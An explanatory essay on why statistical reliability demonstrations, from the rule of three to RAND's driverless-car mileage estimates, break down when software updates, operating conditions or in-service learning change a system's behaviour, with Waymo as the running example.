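# Why statistical reliability demonstrations fail for systems whose behavior keeps shifting

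## What a reliability demonstration is and what it assumes

A reliability demonstration is a statistical argument, based on data from tests or use, that a system's failure rate is below a stated limit. Engineers apply such arguments to nuclear protection systems, flight controls and driverless cars, and drug regulators use the same mathematics for side effects that have not yet appeared in any trial. The engineer infers that a system will keep failing rarely because it has worked for a long time with few or no failures. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, described the techniques as "essentially sophisticated forms of extrapolation". They can go wrong when the system or its environment no longer resembles what it was when the record was made.

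In January 2023 the robotaxi company Waymo passed one million miles on public roads with no human behind the wheel. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) listed no reported injuries, two collisions that met the criteria for a federal crash database (a police report and at least one vehicle that needs towing), and 18 minor contacts, including one with a plastic sign that the wind blew into the car. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single version of the software drove all of those miles, and that the company then installs an update. Whether the old software's record still counts as evidence for the new version depends on what the original inference assumed.

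### The terms

Testers have to define failure before they can count failures. Waymo's million miles contain no failures if a failure is a reported injury, two if it is a collision that qualifies for a crash database, and twenty if it is any contact. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as a mile, an hour or a task.

Software can have a failure rate even though code does not wear out. A program that fails on a particular input will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault, but nobody knows when such an input will next arrive. Littlewood therefore attributes the randomness to how the program is used. This means a failure rate describes a product in a particular environment. He notes that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

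Engineers describe that environment with an operational profile, which lists the situations a system encounters in use and how often each occurs. The frequencies matter as much as the situations. During late-night hours in San Francisco, Waymo's cars encountered 65% fewer pedestrians and 85% fewer cyclists, so a million miles driven mostly at night would have tested the cars much less on both.

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is allowed to work. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a set of proposed state rules, defines it by limits such as geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. Two cities can fall within one domain and still have different profiles. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo, gives rain as an example. The domain may permit the same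 range of rainfall everywhere, but one city gets more of it than another, so the risk differs.

A release is one fixed version of the software, in service until the next update. Waymo approves each configuration as a whole, including the code, hardware, vehicle and intended use.

### A record without failures

The simplest demonstration uses a record with no failures. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and let R = 1 − F be the chance of completing that mile without one. If F is the same for every mile and no mile affects another, the probabilities multiply, so the chance of n failure-free miles in a row is R^n.

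Now take F to be the limit that the engineer wants to rule out. If the true failure rate were exactly F, a clean run of n miles would be a piece of luck with probability R^n, and if the true rate were worse, the luck would have to be greater still. When R^n is small, the clean run is good evidence that the rate is below F. The confidence level attached to that conclusion is

C = 1 − R^n.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock apply this formula to cars and solve it for n, the length of record that a given claim needs: n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

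At 95% confidence, R^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = −2.996. For small F, ln(1 − F) is very nearly −F, so F is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why Littlewood asks for about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that a protection system fails no more than once in a thousand demands.

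Suppose a system completes 100 tasks without a failure. The rule gives an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate, and the exact calculation gives 2.95%. A system that failed on 3% of tasks would get through all 100 about 4.8% of the time (0.97^100), while one that failed on 1% would do so 37% of the time. The clean run can therefore exclude a 3% failure rate, but it does little to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. With only ten tasks the rule is less accurate, giving 30% against an exact 26%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper in medicine, recommends it for samples larger than 30.

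Medicine has used the rule for decades. A safety study of the painkiller methoxyflurane, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, planned for 1,250 patients because finding no liver events among them would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, and treating that limit as an estimate causes problems. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance calls for drug companies to use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appeared only after the trials, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

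Kalra and Paddock use 95% confidence in its strict sense, which describes how often the procedure would give a correct bound if someone repeated the whole test many times. After any single test, the true rate either lies under the bound or does not. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) misreads 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. Calculating that chance for a particular system requires a prior belief about its failure rate. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives 1 − R^(n+1), which is almost the same as the confidence level, so the confusion seldom shows in the arithmetic. Other priors can give very different answers.

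For Waymo's first million miles, which had no reported injuries, the rule of three puts the injury rate below 3 per million miles, which does not rule out a rate as high as that of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) puts the human rate of crashes with any reported injury at 2.80 per million miles in the areas where Waymo drove. A fleet with that rate would have had about a 6% chance of no such crashes in its first million miles. Later evidence was much better, with about four such crashes in 7.14 million driverless miles through October 2023, or 0.6 per million.

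### What the calculation assumes

The formula uses one value of R for every mile in the record, and the conclusion applies the same R to miles not yet driven. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because developers kept wanting to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and read off a reliability level. They warn that this generally fails because the mathematics depends on conditions that do not hold. Four of these conditions matter most here.

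A reliability demonstration requires the system to stay the same throughout. The textbook model treats each trial as a toss of the same, possibly biased, coin, so a record that a company assembles from several releases mixes tosses of different coins. Some statistical models deal with software that improves as its developers correct it, by fitting a trend through the successive versions and extending it. Littlewood points out that this assumes that nothing interrupts the trend and that the very last fix did not happen to make the software worse.

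The situations in the test must also come from the same operational profile as those in later use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "the same" means identical, and they use a maintenance mode to show why. Some critical software has a special combination of inputs that gives maintainers access to its internal data, and the software does not do its normal job while in this mode. The operating records that a customer receives will usually omit the mode because it is not part of ordinary use. If the customer's own application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the new profile differs from the old one in only a single input. No real deployment could meet a literal requirement for identical profiles, but the example shows that the size of a change in the profile is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

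A demonstration also assumes that trials are independent. Each outcome should be unaffected by earlier ones, or else the analyst has to model the dependence. Suppose the 100 tasks in the earlier example were ten tasks run ten times each, on deterministic software in the same conditions. The repeats could only reproduce the first result, so the test would have only ten trials, and the bound would be 26% instead of 3%. Memory can also make trials dependent. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator. Data from one run therefore affects the next, and the standard mathematics appears not to apply. Memory is not a problem if the system clears it between trials. A controller that stores a series of temperature readings to measure how fast a vessel is heating still meets the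 assumption, because the analyst can treat the whole series as one input.

Finally, a reliability demonstration assumes that testers notice and count every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked when a report lists zero events. If testers catch only half of all failures, n trials with no recorded failure bound the rate of failures they would catch at 3/n, and the rate of all failures at 6/n. One failure can also mask another. For cars, undercounting also affects the human driving record used for comparison. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures for human driving understate injuries by 25%.

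### Three ways in which behavior shifts

Updating the car's software breaks the assumption that the system stays the same throughout. An update may introduce a regression, which is a fault in something that worked before. Most updates presumably do not, and many make the system safer. But Littlewood argues that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the record before the fix contains no information about that particular fix. He conservatively treats the corrected program as new and counts only the failure-free operation since the change, so the car's million miles before the update no longer count.

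Waymo approves each release separately. According to Favarò and colleagues, it combines tests of the new configuration with data from earlier ones "that remain behaviorally relevant", checks for regressions, and then introduces the release to the fleet in phases with extra monitoring. This is a reasonable way to run a fleet, but it replaces a mathematical condition with an engineering judgment about which old miles are still relevant. Starting again from zero with each release is also a problem because, as the commentary *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* points out, new revisions of the software arrive long before a fleet can drive enough miles to prove the old one.

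A system's surroundings can change while its software stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood describe assessors examining a moderately critical application whose developer had explicitly tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured them there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. No amount of failure-free operation with GPS available would have revealed this. The jammer broke the assumption that test and use share an operational profile. A change in the situations a system meets, or in how often they occur, is called distribution shift. It can happen within an unchanged operating domain, as when a taxi service begins to attract more daytime riders, or when an operator enlarges the domain. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported that the state's motor vehicle department had approved an amended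 domain for its driverless service on November 21, 2025. The filing also concerns a vehicle platform, formerly named Zeekr and now Ojai, so the domain and the hardware can both come to differ from those in an old record at about the same time.

The remaining kind of shift comes from the system itself, when it keeps learning or inventing in service. Consider a software assistant that writes notes after each task and consults them before the next. Even if nobody installs an update and the mix of tasks stays the same, its performance on task 500 depends on what it kept from the previous 499, so the outcomes are not independent, and its failure rate may drift in either direction. The leftover memory in the Linux kernel is a very small example of the same thing. Clearing the notes after every task would restore independence, but the assistant would no longer learn from earlier tasks.

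Failures are also harder to count in an open-ended system, one that keeps producing behavior or artifacts that are new to its observer. If the assistant writes and uses its own tools, a checklist written in advance may not cover the ways those tools fail. An assessor can use the date of an update to mark where the old record stops. But if a system changes with every task, Littlewood's conservative course would restart the count each time, and the record would never grow longer than one task.

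## How much testing a system that stays fixed would need

Even if a car's software and the traffic around it never changed, so that every assumption behind a reliability demonstration held, ruling out rare failures would take a very long driving record. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long for fully autonomous vehicles, using American human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, American traffic produced 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence either way.

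### The RAND analysis

Kalra and Paddock first ask how many failure-free miles would show that a fleet's failure rate is below the human rate. They use the formula for a record without failures, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). For deaths, the human rate, 1 − R, is 1.09 per 100 million miles, so at 95% confidence n is 2.996 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years.

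The required mileage depends on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, which would reduce the requirement to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million. These figures assume no deaths. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim at 95% confidence.

Since real fleets will have failures, Kalra and Paddock next ask how many miles it would take to estimate the failure rate to a given precision. If a fleet has x deaths, that count varies by chance by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. For a margin of 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, and a safer fleet would need to drive more.

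Their last question is how many miles would show that a fleet is better than human drivers. Let H be the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate. Then

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))².

The term z₁ limits the risk of declaring an improvement that does not exist, and equals 1.645 for a 5% risk. The term z₂ sets the power of the test, which is its chance of detecting a real improvement, and equals 0.842 for 80% power. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, the calculation runs as follows, with rates per 100 million miles:

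- H is 1.09 and λ is 0.872, so the difference is 0.218.
- z₁ + z₂ is 2.487, and 2.487 / 0.218 is 11.41.
- 11.41² is about 130, and 130 × 0.872 is about 113.
- The fleet must drive 113 times 100 million miles, or about 11.3 billion.

Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. The gap of 25 is large enough to stand out from chance variation of about 10. After 5 billion miles, the test would miss a real 20% improvement half the time. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to detect.

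The formula is less reliable for large improvements because it uses a normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend when the expected number of failures is above 30. For a fleet 90% safer than human drivers, the formula gives a requirement of about 70 million miles. But even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show, at 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers.

The same formulas give much smaller numbers for injuries and crashes. The years in the table are for the fleet of 100 cars.

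| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the benchmark, with no failures, at 95% confidence | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
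| Rate is 20% better than the human one, at 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Injuries are about 71 times as frequent as deaths, so answering each question for injuries takes about 1/71 as many miles as for deaths. The required mileage also depends on the policy question. Kalra and Paddock note that regulators could accept evidence that autonomous cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers, which might take fewer miles if the cars are in fact better.

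Derek Jones objected to the choice of 100 cars and called the 400-year figure "just silly" (quoted in Chambers, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list). He calculated that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied that the RAND analysis is about proving a vehicle safe before allowing it to operate on a mass scale. A larger fleet shortens the wait but exposes far more people to a vehicle whose safety is unproven. Large fleets now exist. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 271 million driverless miles for Waymo, though these were not all driven with a single release of the software.

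### Butler and Finelli on aircraft software

Two 1993 papers made much the same argument about aircraft software. Ladkin (2025), also in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, was disappointed that the RAND study cited neither, but found that it reached the same conclusions.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems whose allowed probability of failure is only one in ten million to one in a billion during a flight of one to ten hours. Suppose a system just meets a requirement of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. If its failure rate is constant, its mean time to failure is ten hours divided by one billionth, or 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. Ten copies would reduce the wait to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but Butler and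 Finelli thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Running the tests faster than real time helps with systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. But a flight controller already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Testers also have to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

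Another possible shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. The system would then fail only when at least two versions were wrong at once. If each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, joint failures should be extremely rare, and engineers can calculate the system's failure rate from tests of the individual versions.

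Butler and Finelli showed why this calculation is risky. If joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would have a better than 90% chance of revealing none. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Checking independence at the required level would take as much testing as checking the system directly. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement across successive corrected versions.

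### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the other 1993 paper, used Bayesian inference. According to Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, they asked how much a period of operation should add to an assessor's prior confidence. Littlewood explains their result in simple terms, saying that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure.

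To derive this, let λ be the system's constant failure rate per hour. The chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). The assessor does not know λ and starts by giving every possible value equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, each value has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), so high rates now count for little. The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) under these weights:

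P = ∫ e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The integral of e^(−λa) over that range is 1/a. The numerator is therefore 1/(t₀ + t), the denominator is 1/t₀, and

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, P is one half. For a 90% chance of survival, the future period can be at most one ninth as long as the past one, and for 99%, at most one ninety-ninth. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, t₀ must be about 10 billion hours, the same figure Butler and Finelli obtained.

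This result depends on the equal weights. If the assessor instead starts with a belief equivalent to b hours of failure-free operation, the chance of survival becomes (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). When b is 10 billion hours, a 10,000-hour test barely changes the answer, and nearly all the confidence comes from the initial belief. Strigini makes this point about commercial aviation, where the limited flying before certification "added almost nothing" to whatever confidence engineers already had. Strigini and Littlewood also argued that the other available evidence did not make such high initial confidence plausible.

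Testing can demonstrate more modest requirements. Littlewood calculates that 99% confidence in a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours takes about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing. This would take a little over five years with one copy of the system, and less with several copies running in parallel.

### Reducing the miles

The RAND analysis uses only how far a car has driven and how often it has failed. Strigini considers this unrealistic because any developer would take many precautions, and these justify some confidence before the first road test.

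*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adds such knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the lowest confidence compatible with a few stated prior beliefs and the observed record. In the paper's example, a developer aims to make a car 100 times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the developer has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, considerably more than RAND's 275 million. Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The first assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the odds have to slightly more than double, while the second starts at 1 to 9 and needs a 171-fold increase.

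The reduction in testing is only as trustworthy as the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from simulation or from a safety subsystem that can stop the car without relying on machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Still, 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a very strong claim. Littlewood warns that good development practice is necessary for reliable software, but that no evidence shows it is sufficient. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) applies the aviation argument to cars and concludes that confidence has to come at least partly from sources other than observed safe operation.

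Companies can also measure less severe events. A few million miles can show that a car causes no more injuries than human drivers, and Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles already pointed to a much lower rate of injury crashes. But Kalra and Paddock find that if the true improvement over human drivers is less than about 25%, even injury and crash comparisons take more miles than a fleet of 100 cars can practically drive. Analysts can also use injury data to bound the death rate only if they know how the two are related in autonomous cars, and the ratio for human drivers may not apply. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that fewer disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, do not establish that a car is getting safer. Treating the number of disengagements as a safety measure also gives companies a reason to improve the number instead of the car.

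Simulation can add far more exposure than road tests. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes the idea of running the driving software for tens of billions of miles in a virtual world. The paper points out that a company could accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads, and simulation could add such miles on a much larger scale. Simulated tests support a claimed failure rate only if they are statistically representative of real use, as Littlewood requires.

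Engineers have met this condition in some industries. After regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, engineers tested its protection software on about 46,000 simulated demands. If none fail, that many tests give 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below one in 10,000. The condition is harder to meet with a car simulator, which must reproduce how other road users behave, including how they react to the car. If the simulator never generates a certain kind of pedestrian behavior, more simulated miles will not show how the car handles it. Kalra and Paddock include simulation among the methods that should supplement road testing, but they expect some uncertainty to remain before any public release.

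### A moving benchmark and a fixed vehicle

The RAND calculations treat the human rate H as a known number, which Kalra and Paddock admit is optimistic. One year's data only estimate the underlying rate, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. The two also call the safety record of human driving a "moving target", since the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A calculation that included this uncertainty would require even more miles.

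The benchmark has continued to move both up and down. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, puts the rate at 1.08 in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. Matching the 2021 rate would take 217 million miles without a death, while matching the 2025 rate would take 272 million. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025.

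Location matters even more. Among states with more than 300 deaths, NHTSA's 2025 estimates range from 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts to 1.59 in New Mexico. The required testing would be 526 million miles at the Massachusetts rate and 188 million at the New Mexico rate. Koopman (2025), also in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that this variability gives companies an incentive to choose a favorable baseline, for example by comparing driving in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones.

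The RAND formulas for autonomous vehicles, by contrast, use a single fixed failure rate, with no term for changes to the vehicle. Zhao and colleagues note that developers update their cars while they collect the miles. Kalra and Paddock recognize that the technology will evolve rapidly, and they recommend regulations that can evolve with it. They also say that verifying each improvement statistically would take many millions of miles.

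Butler and Finelli also assume a constant failure probability. They add that if it varied during a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which would take even more testing. Strigini agrees that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging system, but defends the calculation as a best case in which all the evidence is relevant. In that best case, RAND's fleet of 100 cars would have to drive for about 12.5 years without a death or a change to the software.

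## What a change in behavior does to the calculation

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are nearly as many as the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's simplest calculation, but they come from many different releases, and Waymo's operations expanded as the miles accumulated. How much of the evidence still applies after a change depends on the kind of change and on how rare the failures are.

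### Pooling several releases

Suppose ten releases have each driven the same distance. Nine fail at a rate r, and the newest fails at 5r because of a regression. The pooled rate is

(9 × r + 5r) / 10 = 1.4r.

The pooled rate is only 40% above the old one, while people riding with the newest release face five times the old risk. A 40% rise can easily be mistaken for chance variation. Suppose r is one injury crash per 2 million miles and each release drives 1 million miles. The expected total is 7 crashes, compared with 5 if the newest release were as safe as the others. A fleet without the regression would still have 7 or more crashes about 24% of the time.

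If release i drove a share wᵢ of the miles and fails at a rate λᵢ, the pooled rate is the sum of all the wᵢλᵢ. Since no rate can be negative, the newest release's rate is at most the pooled rate divided by that release's share of the miles. This limit is no better than one calculated from the newest release's miles alone. For example, if ten releases each drive n/10 miles without a failure, the rule of three puts the pooled rate below 3/n, and therefore the newest release's rate below 30/n. Applying the rule to the newest release's n/10 miles gives the same limit. The other nine releases add evidence about the newest one only if the analyst has some reason to think that the releases are similar.

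Waymo calculates most of its published crash rates from all its driverless miles to date, because dividing the miles would reduce the analysis's statistical power. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles corresponds to about 182 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. A tenth of the miles would contain about 18 crashes, and the margin of error would grow to roughly 46%. Only about three crashes in the whole record involved a serious injury or a death, so if the miles were divided by software release, most releases would have none.

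Waymo also notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that safety researchers routinely pool data, for example on automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Such studies measure how a technology has affected crashes overall, and a pooled average is enough for that. Waymo treats the safety of a new release as a separate question for its approval process. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks constant changes to the software and vehicles make it difficult to draw definitive conclusions from past miles, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

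A good enough record leaves some room for a bad release. Suppose Waymo's pooled rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles came from ten releases with equal mileage, and the newest had five times the crash rate of each of the others. The nine earlier releases would each have a rate of 0.48, and the newest would have a rate of 2.4, which is still below the 3.77 that Waymo gives for human drivers in the same areas.

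### How many miles each release gets

An analyst who does not want to pool miles across releases can restart the count with each one. Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March. At 4 million a week, a single release would need about 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles. If each release stayed in service for four weeks, it would cover at most 16 million. If no one died in those miles, the analyst could conclude only that the death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, a limit 17 times the human rate that RAND used.

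Claims about more frequent events take much less time. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence when none of the events occurs.

| Claim about one release | Miles | Weeks at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 69 |
| Fewer than 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles | 14 million | 3.6 |
| Fewer than 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 1 |

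The death and injury limits are RAND's national figures, while 0.21 is Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the areas where it operates. One injury during the test would raise the requirement in the last row to 6.2 million miles, which would take about a week and a half.

A real fleet would probably have more injuries than that, since Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. But the local benchmark for injury crashes is also much higher than the national injury rate. At Waymo's average rate, a release would have two or three injury crashes in a week of 4 million miles. Even with eight, the 95% upper bound would be 3.6 per million miles, just under the human rate of 3.77. A week is therefore enough to show that a release has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, if the week is typical and the whole fleet runs the same release.

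Comparing a release with its predecessor takes longer. Suppose a regression doubles the injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 13.5 million miles, or more than three weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The objection that each update invalidates the old evidence is therefore weak for injury crashes and strong for deaths. A company with a fleet of this size that updates its software monthly could repeat the injury demonstration for each release. It would need a fleet about 17 times larger to do the same for deaths.

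### When the conditions change

Shortly after the RAND report came out, Bishop (2016) suggested in a system-safety mailing list thread, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, counting crashes instead of deaths, so that about a million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that this would hold only "under the same range and frequency of conditions as the comparable fleet".

Two standard mathematical bounds apply when that condition fails. Let p(x) be the share of test miles driven in situation x, and q(x) the share of miles in later use. Let f(x) be the chance of a failure during a mile in that situation, which stays the same if the software does. The failure rate is then the sum of p(x)f(x) over all situations in the test, and the sum of q(x)f(x) in later use.

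One bound uses the total variation distance,

D = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

This is the share of miles that would have to move from one situation to another to turn the old profile into the new one. The chance of failure in any mile lies between 0 and 1, so moving a share D of the miles can raise the failure rate by at most D:

new rate ≤ old rate + D.

Suppose 0.1% of miles move to different situations, so D = 0.001. The bound then allows one extra failure per 1,000 miles, or 100,000 per 100 million miles. If the old rate was 1 per 100 million, the bound is correct but useless. To guarantee at most one extra failure per 100 million miles, the two profiles could differ by only one mile per 100 million. Checking that from driving data would take hundreds of millions of miles.

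The other bound uses the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more common a situation is in use than it was in the test. Let M be the largest value of this ratio. Every q(x)f(x) is then at most M times p(x)f(x), so

new rate ≤ M × old rate.

If heavy rain increases from 1% of miles to 3% and everything else becomes slightly less common, the largest ratio of new to old frequency, M, is 3. A failure rate of 1 per 100 million miles can then rise to at most 3 per 100 million. This bound is much better for rare failures because it is proportional to the old rate. But if use includes a situation that was absent from the test, its test probability p(x) is zero, so the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Test data alone also cannot show whether a situation was absent or merely too rare to appear.

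A new kind of driving can dominate the risk even if it makes up a small share of the miles. Suppose the old failure rate is 1 per 100 million miles, and 0.1% of miles are now of a new kind in which the car fails once in 10,000 miles. In 100 million miles, the car drives 100,000 miles of the new kind and fails 10 times on them, compared with one failure in total before the change.

Engineers can reduce the problem by testing the new situation directly, but only if they know about it. For the new miles to add no more than one failure per 100 million miles overall, the car must fail no more than once in 100,000 miles of the new kind. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 failure-free miles in that situation. The fleet would have to drive 300 million miles in ordinary service to accumulate that many.

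Waymo's expansion onto freeways is an example of a known change. Its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips to California passengers in November 2025. Sataua reports that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways a year later, after three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said no injuries or collisions resulted. The low crash rate on surface streets was still correct, but it was poor evidence of how the cars would respond to closed freeway lanes.

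Simulation has the same limitation. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses importance sampling, which generates dangerous situations more often and then gives each result a smaller weight to correct for this. This can greatly reduce the number of simulated miles needed, but the result is still an accident rate for the traffic model that the engineers chose.

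### Situations nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how often a system will meet a new kind of case by counting the kinds it has met exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, so it is called the Good–Turing estimate. If n cases include N₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next case will be of a new kind is N₁/n. For example, if a log contains 1,000 unusual traffic situations and 30 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 3%.

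This works because, if the order of the cases does not matter, a case removed at random from the log is in much the same position as the next case to arrive. The other n − 1 cases lack the removed case's kind only if it was the sole example, which is true for N₁ of the n possible choices. In symbols, a kind with frequency pᵢ has a chance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) of being absent from n − 1 cases and then appearing in the next. The sum of these chances over all kinds is the expected value of N₁/n.

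In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what a billion miles of testing would achieve for a car that meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The answer depends heavily on how many kinds of surprise there are. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testers will see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, testers will see only about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

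In both cases the test produces about 1,000 surprises, so the failure rates look the same, but the Good–Turing estimates are very different. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none will have occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is a new kind is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. Dividing N₁ by the miles driven also estimates the failure rate that would remain if everything seen so far were fixed perfectly. With 100,000 kinds, that rate is about 990 failures per billion miles, down from about 1,000.

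A distribution has a heavy tail when a very large number of rare kinds of event together make up a substantial share of the total. A heavy tail does not invalidate a demonstration for a system that stays the same. In Koopman's example, 1,000 surprises in a billion miles correctly give a rate of one per million miles, however many kinds of surprise there are. But it does not follow that a car must now be much safer because its developers have fixed every failure they saw. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never achieve acceptable safety. Cars would also need some way to detect that they are facing a surprise. Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty more generally to the rarity of safety-critical situations.

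Waymo responds that a fleet driving millions of miles a week regularly meets many challenging situations, and that its crash rates would be higher if its cars could not handle them. This is a good argument about the total risk from the situations its cars have met, including rare ones. It is weaker for deaths, which Waymo agrees it does not yet have enough miles to assess, and for situations that arise later.

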